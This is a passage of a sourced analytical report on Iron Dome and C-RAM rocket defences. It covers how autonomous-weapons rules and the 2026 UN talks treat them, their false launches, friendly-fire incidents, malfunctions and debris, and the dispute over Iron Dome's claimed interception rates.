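Campaigners who want to ban "killer robots" have mostly not opposed these weapons. In a 2020 paper, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, judged that Iron Dome and Phalanx seem to remain under meaningful human control. It reasoned that they operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, fire at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them.

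Each reason reflects a concern in the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A weapon that fires only at objects such as mortar shells in flight doesn't have to tell civilians from fighters, the judgement that troubles lawyers most. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains another worry, that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. The crew of a gun with a 2 km range knows closely where it will strike, and the attacker's fire determines when. Mistakes and falling debris can still harm civilians, so firing only at objects reduces the legal problem without removing it.

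American policy explicitly allows this leniency. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot.

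The U.S. Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to conduct a special review of most new ones before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. A C-RAM gun in automatic mode at an airfield fits this exemption almost exactly. If people approve each engagement, the gun arguably doesn't count as autonomous. A battery that protects a whole city would stretch the phrase "static defense" of an installation, though the directive doesn't bind Israel.

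Britain reached a similar result through its doctrine, which reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". No gun or missile battery in service can do that, so a Phalanx counts as only automated even when it selects targets and fires by itself. Bode and Watts criticise this definition, and a House of Lords committee recommended aligning it with other countries' definitions.

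The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, set out a stricter position in May 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armies may use them, along with supervision that lets a person intervene in time. Both systems satisfy the limit on targets. Iron Dome fits less well with the ICRC's preference for places without civilians, because it protects towns. Timely intervention is also doubtful when the crew has three seconds.

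Bode and Watts think this tolerance has a downside. As more countries buy automated air defences, a reduced human role becomes normal without debate, and that norm may later apply to weapons that do target people. They support the first claim well by documenting decades of automation in widely sold systems. The second is a prediction, and the definitions above are at least meant to prevent that outcome by treating objects and people differently as targets.

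### The UN talks in 2026

States have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted its final report, which lists elements for a possible agreement but does not settle whether that agreement would be legally binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

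The following month, the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 for negotiations on rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The five include the countries that developed C-RAM and Iron Dome.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the expert report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 states wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed only to keep working towards possible rules by 2028 and left their legal status open, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

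A treaty of the kind campaigners propose would probably not ban C-RAM or Iron Dome. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. A C-RAM gun in automatic mode meets that definition. But the statement calls for prohibiting only certain autonomous weapons and regulating the others, and Stop Killer Robots wants the prohibition to cover weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control. Rocket defences would most likely be regulated, and the rules could set how long a crew may leave the weapon in automatic mode and what the crew must be able to see.

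## False alarms, friendly aircraft, misfires and falling debris

Rocket defences can fire at nothing, fire at their own side, launch an interceptor that malfunctions, or destroy a rocket and hurt someone with the wreckage. These failures happen at different points between detection and landing, so a supervisor has a fair chance of catching some and almost no chance of catching others.

### Firing at nothing

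Late on Sunday 25 March 2018, while Hamas was holding a live-fire exercise in Gaza, Iron Dome crews launched a series of interceptors over southern Israel. Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters, but nobody had fired a rocket. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say* (2018), military experts saw from the data that the explosions in the sky were interceptors destroying themselves after finding no target. The military admitted the mistake forty minutes after the sirens.

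Reports of how many missiles Iron Dome launched differ by a factor of two. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, gives 10. The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* gives 11, and Gross's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* gives about 20. At $50,000 per missile, the mistake cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

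Ynetnews' *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* reported that an air force inquiry found neither human nor technical error. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said the military had raised the system's sensitivity because of demonstrations planned in Gaza. The radar picked up machine-gun fire that seemed to be heading for the community of Zikim, and the track looked ballistic. Bullets follow a ballistic path, as a coasting rocket does, but they return a much weaker echo and slow down faster, so the higher sensitivity presumably let in echoes that the software would normally have discarded.

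The failure was therefore in detection. Given the false track, the predicted impact point and the decision to fire were reasonable. Haimovich said the crew had five seconds to decide at a range of 5 km, and that the battery commander was right to intercept. The commander could hardly have caught the error on the first launch, because his information came from the same radar that had produced the false track. He had a better chance on later launches, after the first interceptors had found no target, but from the cabin an interceptor with no target may look much like one that missed.

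Haimovich also told reporters that in quiet periods he would intercept threats he would ignore in a war, and would send twice as many interceptors if necessary. This fits the firing rule described earlier, because saving an interceptor matters less when no other rockets are coming. At the 5 percent threshold in that example, firing would be the right choice even though nineteen out of twenty such launches would be wasted.

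But the rule as stated omits the effects of false alarms on the ground. Gross notes that people may take later sirens less seriously. About two hours after the interceptor launches, an Israeli tank fired on two Hamas observation posts, although the military already knew there had been no rockets. The military said it took any fire towards Israel seriously. Without the interceptors and sirens, it might not have responded to the gunfire.

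Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reported a smaller incident in November 2015, when the Ashkelon battery fired one missile at gunfire inside Gaza after an upgrade had made the system highly sensitive. The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border* describes another false launch, on a Thursday morning during a period of border demonstrations, which the military attributed to "incorrect identification". In the 2015 and 2018 cases, whoever chose the sensitivity setting was better placed to prevent the error than the officer, because they had days to think about it and the officer had five seconds.

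### Friendly aircraft

During the fighting with Hamas in May 2021, an Iron Dome battery shot down a Skylark, a small Israeli reconnaissance drone. The newspaper Haaretz first reported the incident and the military confirmed it, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021). Larger military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio query. The Skylark is launched by hand, weighs about 7 kg and very probably carries no such equipment.

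The preliminary investigation, as relayed by The Jewish Press (2021), found that the battery had followed its procedures. The drone's operator belonged to the Artillery Corps, while the air force runs Iron Dome. The operator had not coordinated the flight and did not answer an inquiry about it. The two branches failed to exchange information before the crew had to decide anything. The inquiry was the kind of check a supervisor should make, and when no answer came, shooting down an uncrewed aircraft was a safer mistake than letting a possible threat through.

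The same thing happened in the north after Hezbollah began attacking in October 2023. Calcalist's *Iron Dome's new nemesis*, written about eight months into that fighting, describes a Tamir destroying a Skylark near the border town of Shlomi. Senior officers told the paper that crews had misidentified and shot down several of the unit's drones. Crews also fired at flocks of migrating cranes, whose height, speed and weak radar echo resemble a drone's. One officer said that crews launch when they are in doubt.

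In May 2024, Michael Pruden, a US Marine Corps lieutenant colonel, told a conference that 40 percent of the drones Israel knocked out were its own. This much-quoted figure is less useful than it looks. Trevithick (2024), in *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones*, notes that Pruden gave no period or place. Pruden seemed to be talking about troops on the front line in Gaza, who use many weapons besides Iron Dome. His figure is also a share of drones knocked out, so it can be high even when only a tiny share of shots are fired at friendly drones.

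In July 2021, Israel's Channel 12 reported that a Tamir fired at a rocket that May had gone after an Israeli F-15 fighter. According to Israel National News, the missile changed direction and locked on to the plane when it entered the interception area. Operators on the ground blew the missile up. Fragments hit the plane, but the pilots landed safely. Shoval (2021) writes in *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* that the crews noticed the error only seconds before impact. In a statement printed in The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome missile almost hit IAF aircraft during Gaza operation*, the military called the incident complex and said the air force was investigating, but gave no cause.

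The Tamir's guidance may explain why it threatened the F-15. According to CSIS, the missile first takes guidance from the battery's radar over a data link and also carries its own seeker. Once the seeker is in control, a large aircraft nearby may give it a stronger signal than the rocket. If that happened, the crew fired correctly and the fault arose in flight, when a person could still intervene. Someone probably saved the F-15 by doing the job of the battery commander in the IDF's *Clear Skies Ahead*, who tracks interceptors towards their targets from the command centre.

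### Interceptors that malfunction

A Tamir interceptor killed Petty Officer David Moshe Ben Shitrit, aged 21, and wounded two other sailors on 25 August 2024, when it exploded above their patrol boat off northern Israel during a Hezbollah rocket and drone attack. Fabian (2024) reports in *Israeli Navy sailor killed, two hurt by interceptor missile amid Hezbollah attack* that the military at first considered two explanations. Either the missile had left the drone it was chasing and locked on to the boat, or, less probably, it had hit the drone directly overhead and the fragments had fallen on the crew. Israel National News later reported the inquiry's estimate that a rare malfunction had made the missile switch targets.

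The air force told Fabian that it had never encountered a switch of this kind. That seems to conflict with Channel 12's account of the F-15, in which a missile also switched from its target to an Israeli aircraft. Perhaps the 2021 inquiry found a different cause, or the air force meant only that no missile had ever switched to a ship. The error would also have been harder to catch with the boat than with the F-15. The drone and the boat were close together, so the crew would have had very little time to see the missile turn and order it to self-destruct.

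Other interceptors fell because of confirmed or suspected malfunctions. On the night of 5 November 2023, one came down near Rishon LeZion, just south of Tel Aviv, during a rocket attack on the area. Social media posts claimed that misfired interceptors had hit homes, businesses and a hospital. The Dispatch's *Did an Iron Dome Missile Fail and Fall on Tel Aviv?* found that an interceptor had malfunctioned but could not confirm damage to any building. The military said parts of one interceptor had fallen because of a technical malfunction and that it had no reports of injuries. Another interceptor crashed in central Israel on 2 December. Dawn reported no injuries, and the military was examining a possible technical malfunction.

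Faults can also let rockets through. On 2 May 2023 several rockets hit residential parts of Sderot, and one wounded three people, according to JNS's *‘Technical error’ caused Iron Dome to malfunction during Gaza terror onslaught*. The military's chief spokesman said the next morning that nothing was wrong with the system, but an investigation then found a technical failure, as The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome tech failure let in Gaza rockets* (2023) reported. Nine days after the Sderot attack, a rocket hit an apartment building in Rehovot, killing one person and lightly injuring eight. The Jerusalem Post quotes the same spokesman as blaming a technical malfunction, although the system had fired as intended. DefenseMirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone* describes a battery fault at Ashkelon in May 2021 that also let rockets through. A supervisor can do little about a hidden fault during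 an attack except order another shot if time remains.

On 6 August 2024 an Israeli missile aimed at a Hezbollah drone hit a highway near Nahariya and fatally wounded Mikhael Sammarah, a 27-year-old student. The military first said that an Iron Dome interceptor had malfunctioned (Fabian 2024, *IDF says impact on northern highway caused by Iron Dome interceptor*). Nearly six months later it confirmed that the missile came from SPYDER, a different short-range system that Israel had only just begun to use. The Times of Israel's *IDF confirms interceptor that killed man in August was from auxiliary defense* also reports a claim by the public broadcaster Kan that the military had skipped some steps in rushing SPYDER into service. The military said it had deployed the system in an orderly way.

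In a loading accident in December 2011, about 20 Tamirs fell off a vehicle at an air force maintenance site because soldiers had not properly secured the cases. Nobody was hurt. Ben-Yishai's *Iron Dome missiles damaged* gives the army's damage estimate as hundreds of thousands of dollars, while The Jerusalem Post's *Disaster averted* puts it at about $1 million by counting all 20 missiles as lost. Senior officials called the accident severe negligence. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2012) reports that a lieutenant received 21 days' detention and a sergeant 14. It also explains that the warheads were safe because they arm only after a sensor detects the acceleration of launch. A supervisor could easily have prevented the accident by checking the straps.

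### Where the pieces go

A successful interception still leaves wreckage. If the Tamir's fragments set off the rocket's warhead, the explosive is gone, but the rocket's casing and motor tube keep falling, along with the remains of the Tamir. A Tamir and a Qassam 3 each weigh about 90 kg at launch, so if a crew fires two interceptors at one Qassam, the interceptors may drop more metal than the rocket contained.

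The wreckage keeps the rocket's forward speed until the air slows it. The table uses the drag-free 20 km rocket from the start of the report, intercepted on its way down.

| Height of interception | Time until an unslowed piece lands | Distance it travels forward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 m | 11.7 s | 3.7 km |
| 2,000 m | 7.2 s | 2.3 km |
| 1,000 m | 3.4 s | 1.1 km |

The heavy pieces travel furthest, as they do when a rocket breaks up by itself. The debris therefore falls in a strip between the point below the interception and where the rocket would have landed, and wind pushes the lighter pieces sideways. Real rockets come down more steeply than this, so the strip is shorter, but it can still cross a neighbourhood that the rocket would have flown over.

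Falling fragments are still much less dangerous than a warhead that lands. Suppose a warhead endangers everyone in the open within 30 m, an area of about 2,800 square metres, and that an interception which sets it off in the air leaves 20 heavy pieces, each endangering half a square metre. The dangerous area shrinks to 10 square metres. If one interception in ten leaves the warhead intact, the average rises to about 290 square metres, almost all of it from the intact warheads. These numbers are invented, but over a wide range of values the danger to people on the ground depends mostly on whether the explosive goes off in the air.

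On 18 November 2024, a missile whose warhead survived interception did less harm than a rocket that got through, though where each one landed accounts for some of the difference. All Israel News' *IDF investigates 2 Iron Dome failures in one day* (2024) reports that an interceptor struck a large Hezbollah missile 12 km up and broke it apart without setting off the warhead, which fell on the eastern edge of Tel Aviv's suburbs and exploded, wounding five people. The same day, the defences stopped three of four Fajr-5 rockets, whose warheads hold up to 100 kg of explosive. The fourth hit a house in the northern town of Shfaram and killed Safaa Awad, a teacher who had gone to her shelter. More than 30 other people were hurt or treated for shock.

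The interceptor that broke up the large missile belonged to David's Sling, the layer above Iron Dome, despite the article's title. The military called that interception a success, as The Jerusalem Post (2024) noted, but had to amend its statement after the police contradicted it. Airwars (2021), which records civilian harm in wars, lists four to six people injured in a May 2021 incident in which police reported remnants of a rocket intercepted by Iron Dome. A supervisor's veto would not have helped, because the rocket would probably have done more harm than the debris.

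If the system misclassifies a rocket that would have landed in a field and shoots it down over a town, it wastes two interceptors and exposes people to falling fragments for no benefit.

### The gun's own rounds

C-RAM's ammunition falls to the ground along with its targets. The U.S. Army doesn't seem to have published how often the 20 mm rounds fail to self-destruct, but if one in a hundred did, a four-second burst of 300 rounds would scatter three live ones over the surrounding area. Unlike Iron Dome's Tamir interceptor, a 20 mm round can't be ordered to self-destruct in flight, so the operators' only safeguard is to decide beforehand which directions the gun may fire in.

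This matters in Baghdad's Green Zone, the guarded district of embassies and government offices, because the city surrounds it. After an attack there, a dud 20 mm round, a fragment of an intercepted rocket and a rocket that fell short may all lie in the same few streets. No official investigation tracing an injury or a damaged house to a C-RAM round appears to be public, so such claims remain unconfirmed. The lack of public findings isn't strong evidence of safety, since the Army classified its analyses of engagements. Published accounts also don't settle whether the gun hit the drone that came down inside the American embassy compound on 17 March 2026 before it fell.

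### Why there is no error rate

The public can't calculate errors per shot for either system because it has no count of errors or shots. Israel announces interceptions but doesn't regularly publish how many Tamirs it launches. According to Calcalist, Israel had released no total of mistaken shots at its own aircraft in the north. The public learned of the F-15 incident from a television report two months later. Videos capture interceptors that fall in cities but usually miss those that fall in the sea.

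First reports are also unreliable in both directions. In June 2025 the military suspected that a failed interceptor had hit a square in Haifa, where three people were lightly hurt. The Times of Israel (2025) reported the next day that an Iranian ballistic missile, which the defences had not detected correctly, had hit the square. A count based on the first day's news would have attributed both the Haifa impact and Sammarah's death to Israel's interceptors, but Iron Dome was responsible for neither.

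Even complete records wouldn't give one meaningful rate, because the four failures depend on different things. False launches build up with the hours a battery spends on watch, and friendly fire depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. Malfunctions can be counted per interceptor launched, and debris injuries per interception over populated ground. On the night of 25 March 2018 there were no rockets, so Iron Dome's error rate per shot was 100 percent. In May 2021 it made hundreds of interceptions, so one lost drone and one damaged fighter would barely affect the error rate per shot.

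## What an interception rate counts, and the dispute over Iron Dome's

After most rounds of fighting, Israel announces an interception rate, which is the number of successful interceptions divided by a larger total. Announcements usually give the rate but leave at least one of the two numbers vague.

The numerator of an interception rate depends on what counts as a success. An interceptor can break up a rocket but leave its warhead live, as one did near Tel Aviv in November 2024. *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* (Armstrong 2018), which compares four rounds of rocket fire, raises the possibility that the army counted "probable" interceptions in 2012 but only confirmed ones in 2014.

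The denominator of an interception rate varies far more than the numerator. It can count every rocket fired, every rocket that reached Israel, every rocket heading for a populated area, or only those at which a battery fired. In October 2012 armed groups in Gaza fired 86 rockets within a few days, and Iron Dome shot down eight, or 9 percent. *Is Iron Dome a Failure?* (Pontz 2012) asked the Israeli army why the share was so small, and Captain Eytan Buchman, a spokesman, described selective engagement. The 9 percent mostly reflects where the rockets were heading.

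### One war, five rates

Most accounts agree that Iron Dome made 735 interceptions during the 50-day war between Israel and armed groups in Gaza in the summer of 2014. Its interception rate ranges from 16 to 91 percent, depending on which rockets are counted in the denominator.

| Total underneath | Number | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rockets engaged: 735 stopped, 70 missed | 805 | 91% |
| Rockets stopped, plus 225 that hit built-up areas | 960 | 77% |
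| The same, with a higher count of 244 hits | 979 | 75% |
| A quarter of everything fired | 1,149 | 64% |
| Everything fired | 4,594 | 16% |

The first two rows use figures from *Rocket Warfare in Operation Protective Edge* by Yiftah Shapir, an analyst at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. Shapir treats the 91 percent as a measure of the missile and the 77 percent as the better measure of the defence. The difference comes from at least 155 projectiles that landed in built-up areas without an interception attempt. Some were fired from too close, and some fell where no battery was on duty. At least one, the rocket that hit Yehud, about a kilometre from Ben Gurion Airport, got through because an operator decided not to intercept it. That strike led foreign airlines to cancel their flights.

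The higher count of hits comes from Uzi Rubin's *Israel's Air and Missile Defense During the 2014 Gaza War* (2015). Rubin also counted Hezbollah's rockets in 2006.

The 64 percent figure assumes that a quarter of the projectiles were threatening. That is a reasonable guess, since about 23 percent of Hezbollah's rockets fell in built-up areas in 2006 and Armstrong puts the threatening share in 2014 at 24 percent. But the 4,594 projectiles include mortar shells, perhaps a third of the total, and Rubin notes that Iron Dome did not engage mortars fired from within 4 km. The figure is therefore an unfair measure of the missile's performance. It is closer to a measure of the protection people received, because mortars caused most of the deaths. Shapir counts five civilians and eleven soldiers killed by mortar fire, and two people killed by rockets.

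Those two both died in what the army classed as open spaces. One was Auda al-Wadj, the Bedouin man killed near Dimona. The first three totals leave out rockets that land in open spaces, so neither death lowers those rates. Shapir calls the definition of a built-up area effectively arbitrary.

A national figure also averages places with very different protection. Rubin published an unofficial breakdown by region:

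| Region, 2014 | Rockets and shells | Interceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communities next to Gaza | 2,248 | 67 |
| Sderot | 182 | 47 |
| Ashdod | 371 | 170 |
| Tel Aviv area | 134 | 66 |

For two cities he could estimate a true rate, because local sources reported how many rockets came down in residential areas. Iron Dome stopped 66 of the 69 rockets that needed stopping around Tel Aviv, or 96 percent, and 170 of 185 at Ashdod, or 92 percent. Rubin attributes the difference to crews firing two interceptors at each rocket aimed at Tel Aviv and one elsewhere. But if a single interceptor succeeds 92 percent of the time and misses are independent, two should stop more than 99 percent. Tel Aviv's lower rate could point to the shared faults described earlier, but only three rockets got through there, too few to settle the question, and one of them seems to have been the Yehud rocket.

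### The official figures from 2011 to 2026

The official rates have to be pieced together from different reports. All Israel News gives the 2011 figure. For 2012, CSIS reports an official claim of 85 percent of about 400 rockets heading for population centres or strategic sites, Rubin gives 84 percent, and the army's own counts work out to 88 percent. Binnie (2019) got the May 2019 rate from an army spokesman, and Janes, the defence publisher, reported the May 2021 rate. *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*, in The National Interest, gives the August 2022 figures, and *Iron Dome nearly 99% effective against incoming missiles, maker Rafael's chairman says* (Scheer, 2026) gives the latest.

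| Fighting | Claimed rate | Projectiles fired | Interceptions announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 75% | Not given | Not given |
| November 2012 | 84–88% | 1,506 | 421 |
| Summer 2014 | About 90% | About 4,500 | 735 |
| May 2019 | 86% | 690 | 240 |
| May 2021 | About 90% | 4,070 in ten days | Not given at the time |
| August 2022 | 97% | About 1,175 | 380 |
| October 2023 to May 2026 | 98–99% | About 40,000 | "Most" |

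The rates don't all measure the same thing, though they look like steady progress with one bad week in 2019. The 90 percent for 2014 is a share of rockets engaged, while the 86 percent for 2019 is a share of rockets fired at urban areas. A battery out of position would therefore have lowered the 2019 figure but not the 2014 one. Published figures also differ for the same war, with All Israel News giving 80 percent for 2014.

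Iron Dome has still probably improved somewhat. Ynetnews reported during the 2022 fighting that the military had upgraded the algorithms, the radar, the control system and the interceptor. It also gave another explanation for the results, that Islamic Jihad was fighting without Hamas that time and could not launch as many rockets at once.

The National Interest instead measures the share of all rockets fired that hit a populated area, and finds that it fell from 3.6 percent in 2014 to 2.8 percent in 2021 and 1.0 percent in 2022. This measure would be valuable with an independent count of hits, but the 2022 figure is derived from the army's claimed 97 percent interception rate. The article uses that rate and the army's 380 interceptions to calculate that 392 rockets were threatening, and concludes that 12 got through.

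The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Yuval Steinitz, the chairman of Rafael, told a conference in May 2026 that Hamas and Hezbollah had fired some 40,000 rockets since October 2023 and that Iron Dome had intercepted "most of them", with a success rate of "around 98%, even 99%". The two statements are inconsistent if both refer to all 40,000. Iron Dome engages rockets selectively, so it intercepted only about a sixth of the rockets fired in 2014 and a third in 2022.

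The 98 to 99 percent could mean at least two things. It could be the share of engaged rockets that the interceptors destroyed. If between a quarter and two-fifths of the 40,000 rockets were threatening and batteries engaged all of them, then between 100 and 320 got through in about two and a half years. Or it could be the share of all rockets that did not hit a town. That share was already 99 percent in 2022 by The National Interest's count, but this measure credits the system with every rocket that fell in a field or blew up on its launcher. Steinitz's remark, as Scheer reports it, doesn't make clear which he meant, or whether he left out drones, which have been harder to stop. He also runs the company that sells the system, so the number isn't good evidence that Iron Dome improved after 2022.

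Interception rates for Iranian ballistic missiles are also easily confused with Iron Dome's. The figures of 86 percent for the June 2025 war and 92 percent for the 2026 war describe Arrow, David's Sling and the other layers working together, but the first happens to match Iron Dome's rate for May 2019. Scheer's report adds to the confusion by crediting Iron Dome with intercepting most of Iran's missiles. Steinitz said that "only several dozens" of about 1,500 missiles were not intercepted. A failure rate of 8 to 14 percent would mean 120 to 210 missiles, so either his count is too low or the official rates leave out missiles that the defence chose to ignore.

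### The argument from smoke trails

Theodore Postol, a professor of science and national security policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the best-known critic of these figures. After the 1991 Gulf War, American officials had claimed that Patriot missiles stopped 95 percent of the Iraqi Scuds they engaged, and later cut this to 59 percent. Postol was among the analysts who thought the true rate was below 10 percent.

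*An Explanation of the Evidence of Weaknesses in the Iron Dome* (Postol, 2014) bases its case against the system on counting an interception only if it destroys the rocket's warhead. By the time an interceptor arrives, the back of the rocket is an empty pipe. Putting holes in the pipe does not help, because the pieces still fall in the same area and the warhead still explodes on the ground.

The second step concerns the Tamir's fuse. According to Postol, it shines a laser beam outwards from the front of the missile, and the beam reflects off the rocket's nose as the two pass each other. The Tamir's warhead sits about a metre further back. In a head-on encounter the two pass at roughly 1,200 m/s, so the nose takes about three-quarters of a millisecond to draw level with the warhead after crossing the beam. The fuse sets the moment of detonation during that interval.

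Even a head-on approach can fail. The fragments fly out sideways at about 2,100 m/s and take half a millisecond to reach a rocket one metre away, which moves 57 cm in that time. If the fuse fires half a millisecond late, the fragments arrive another 60 cm back, which on a two-metre Qassam can mean hitting the empty tube instead of the explosive. Beyond about a metre, the fragments are also spread so thinly that they are unlikely to set off the warhead.

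Postol argues that an interceptor approaching a rocket from the side or from behind has practically no chance of success. An interceptor chasing a rocket detects the tail first, he says, and its fuse cannot determine how far ahead the warhead is. Any fragments that reach the warhead strike at a shallow angle and tend to bounce off.

The last step is to find out how the interceptors approached. Postol estimated that the rockets fall at about 60 to 70 degrees, so a Tamir meeting one head-on should be climbing steeply when it explodes. In photographs and videos of smoke trails from November 2012, he saw mostly interceptors that were diving, flying level or turning to chase the rockets. Perhaps 10 to 20 percent looked head-on. He multiplied the upper figure by a chance of 0.3 to 0.6 that a head-on approach destroys the warhead, which gives 6 to 12 percent. He lowered this to "5 percent or less"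 because he thought the true head-on share was smaller and had no information on how closely the missiles passed. The first footage he studied from July 2014 looked no better to him.

Two other engineers reached different conclusions from the same kind of material. Richard Lloyd, a warhead specialist who had worked for Raytheon, estimated an interception rate of 30 to 40 percent. Mordechai Shefer, a former Rafael engineer who had won the Israel Defense Prize for work on air-to-air missiles, went much further than Postol. According to Bellingcat's *Don't Doubt the Iron Dome*, he claimed that the interceptors were blowing themselves up in staged pursuit of rockets that the army had invented for psychological effect. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, notes that he offered no data. If the interceptors had been chasing invented rockets, so many real ones would have kept landing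 in the towns below that residents could hardly have missed them.

### What a camera can see

Postol and Lloyd, both specialists, watched similar clips and made similar assumptions about the warhead, but their estimates differ by a factor of at least six, which is already a reason to treat such estimates with caution.

Bellingcat's main objection is that the films show the Tamir's trail but not the rocket it is chasing. In 1991 both the Patriot and the Scud were large enough to see, but a Qassam or a Grad is too small, and many of the clips were shot at night. The films also hide depth, so a trail that seems to cross the sky from left to right may be coming towards the camera as well, and an interceptor steers until the last moment.

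Postol filled this gap with his assumption of steep descent, which is most accurate near the ground. The drag-free 20 km rocket from earlier sections flies level at the top of its path, and when it has fallen to 3,000 m it is still heading only 32 degrees below the horizontal. Air resistance makes the real angle steeper, but a Tamir that meets such a rocket high up can be flying nearly level and still be head-on. Postol's method would count that as an attack from the side.

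Postol's result also depends heavily on his estimate that an interceptor approaching from the side has zero chance of destroying the rocket's warhead. If side approaches succeeded half the time, the overall rate would be 46 to 52 percent, with the same 20 percent of interceptors approaching head-on. He based the zero on an assumed fuse and warhead because he didn't have the Tamir's specifications. *Israel's anti-rocket system may not be destroying the warheads* (Physics Today, 2014) summarises his argument and describes an interceptor warhead that releases a spray of metal rods. Bellingcat answers that a patent shows Rafael already knew by 2006 that a scaled-down Patriot warhead would not work on small rockets. Neither the patent nor the film of a 2007 test from which Postol claimed to have identified the warhead proves what Rafael put into the Tamir.

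He also argued that a successful interception should show two explosions, first the Tamir's and then the rocket's. Bellingcat points out that they come only a few thousandths of a second apart, and that Rafael's test film, which shows both, was shot at about 10,000 frames a second. An ordinary video camera records 30 frames a second, so explosions three milliseconds apart fall within the same frame about nine times in ten.

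Some of the photographs Postol used as supporting evidence don't show what he thought. Bellingcat traced four of them. One rocket casing, whose holes he attributed to a Tamir that exploded too late, had been photographed in 2009, before Iron Dome existed. Another came from an open field near the Gaza border, where the system would have had no reason to fire. These errors undermine the examples but don't affect his geometrical argument.

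Bellingcat's case is uneven. It spends a good deal of space on the critics' associations and motives. Some of this is relevant, since the military journalist Reuven Pedatzur, who publicised the 5 percent estimate, favoured the rejected laser. But Bellingcat also assumes that if Iron Dome had failed, the more than a thousand larger rockets fired in 2014 would have left about a thousand craters in cities. If the usual share held, three-quarters of them would have missed built-up areas anyway.

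### Craters and police reports

Postol held that warheads fall in the defended area when they survive interception, so his estimate that most do survive can be tested without any film.

In November 2012 the army reported 421 interceptions and 58 hits on urban areas, a total of 479 threatening rockets. A 5 percent interception rate would mean that about 455 of them exploded in or near towns in eight days, and Lloyd's 30 to 40 percent would mean roughly 290 to 335. The Israeli police, whose figures Pedatzur and others used against the army, counted 109. Adding the police count to the 421 interceptions gives a rate of 79 percent, well below the 88 percent implied by the army's count of hits but far above 5 percent. *How Many Rockets Did Iron Dome Shoot Down?* (Shapir 2013) was among the first published replies to the critics.

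The two official counts still differ by almost a factor of two, and the critics were right to press this. Armstrong suggests two possible reasons. The army counts a rocket that breaks in half as one launch, while the police may count two landing sites, and the two may also draw the edge of an urban area in different places. The army and police counts for 2006 also differed, but only by 901 to 972. An explanation based on boundaries has to account for why the gap was so much wider in 2012.

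Property damage is another way to check interception rates. The state compensates Israelis for war damage with no minimum, so even scratched paint on a car qualifies. JTA's *Iron Dome ineffective, says MIT scientist* (2014) reported that Postol relied on insurance claims as well as film. In *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated*, he told Tucker that rockets were hitting many more buildings than the government admitted, that the claims would show this, and that Israel could end the argument by publishing them.

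Rubin did so a few months later:

| | 2006, Lebanon | 2012, Gaza | 2014, Gaza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron Dome batteries | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Rockets per death | 79 | 320 | 1,500 |
| Damage claims per rocket | 6.35 | 2.45 | 1.01 |
| Compensation per rocket, shekels | 114,000 | 36,000 | 20,000 |

Shelters can't explain the fall in damage, although critics had credited sirens and shelters for the low number of deaths. Bellingcat quotes Rubin on this point: "Real estate cannot take shelter". Rubin concluded that Iron Dome had saved about 50 Israeli lives. By the test Postol had proposed, the claims for 2014 were evidence against his position.

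But the comparison assumes that the rockets and the shelters were about the same in all three campaigns. Hezbollah's rockets in 2006 carried bigger warheads on average than those from Gaza. Israel also spent $384 million on shelters and reinforced buildings between 2005 and 2012, and increased the number of warning zones from 25 in 2006 to 248 in 2015, so that fewer people ignored alarms meant for somewhere else. Rubin thought Iron Dome had made people careless, and pointed out that at least three of the five people killed in 2012 had ignored instructions, one of them while filming the rocket that hit him. His point about behaviour is reasonable, but the comparison still has to account for the ten thousand new shelters in homes near Gaza.

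He also left out a campaign, the one around Gaza in the winter of 2008–2009.

### Four campaigns compared

Armstrong's method starts from the same observation as Rubin's, that a destroyed rocket harms neither people nor buildings, while a shelter protects only people. Better interception alone should therefore reduce deaths, injuries and damage claims per rocket by about the same proportion, while better shelters and warnings alone should reduce only deaths and injuries. Armstrong used the fall in claims to estimate interception, and any further fall in casualties (deaths and injuries combined) to estimate civil defence.

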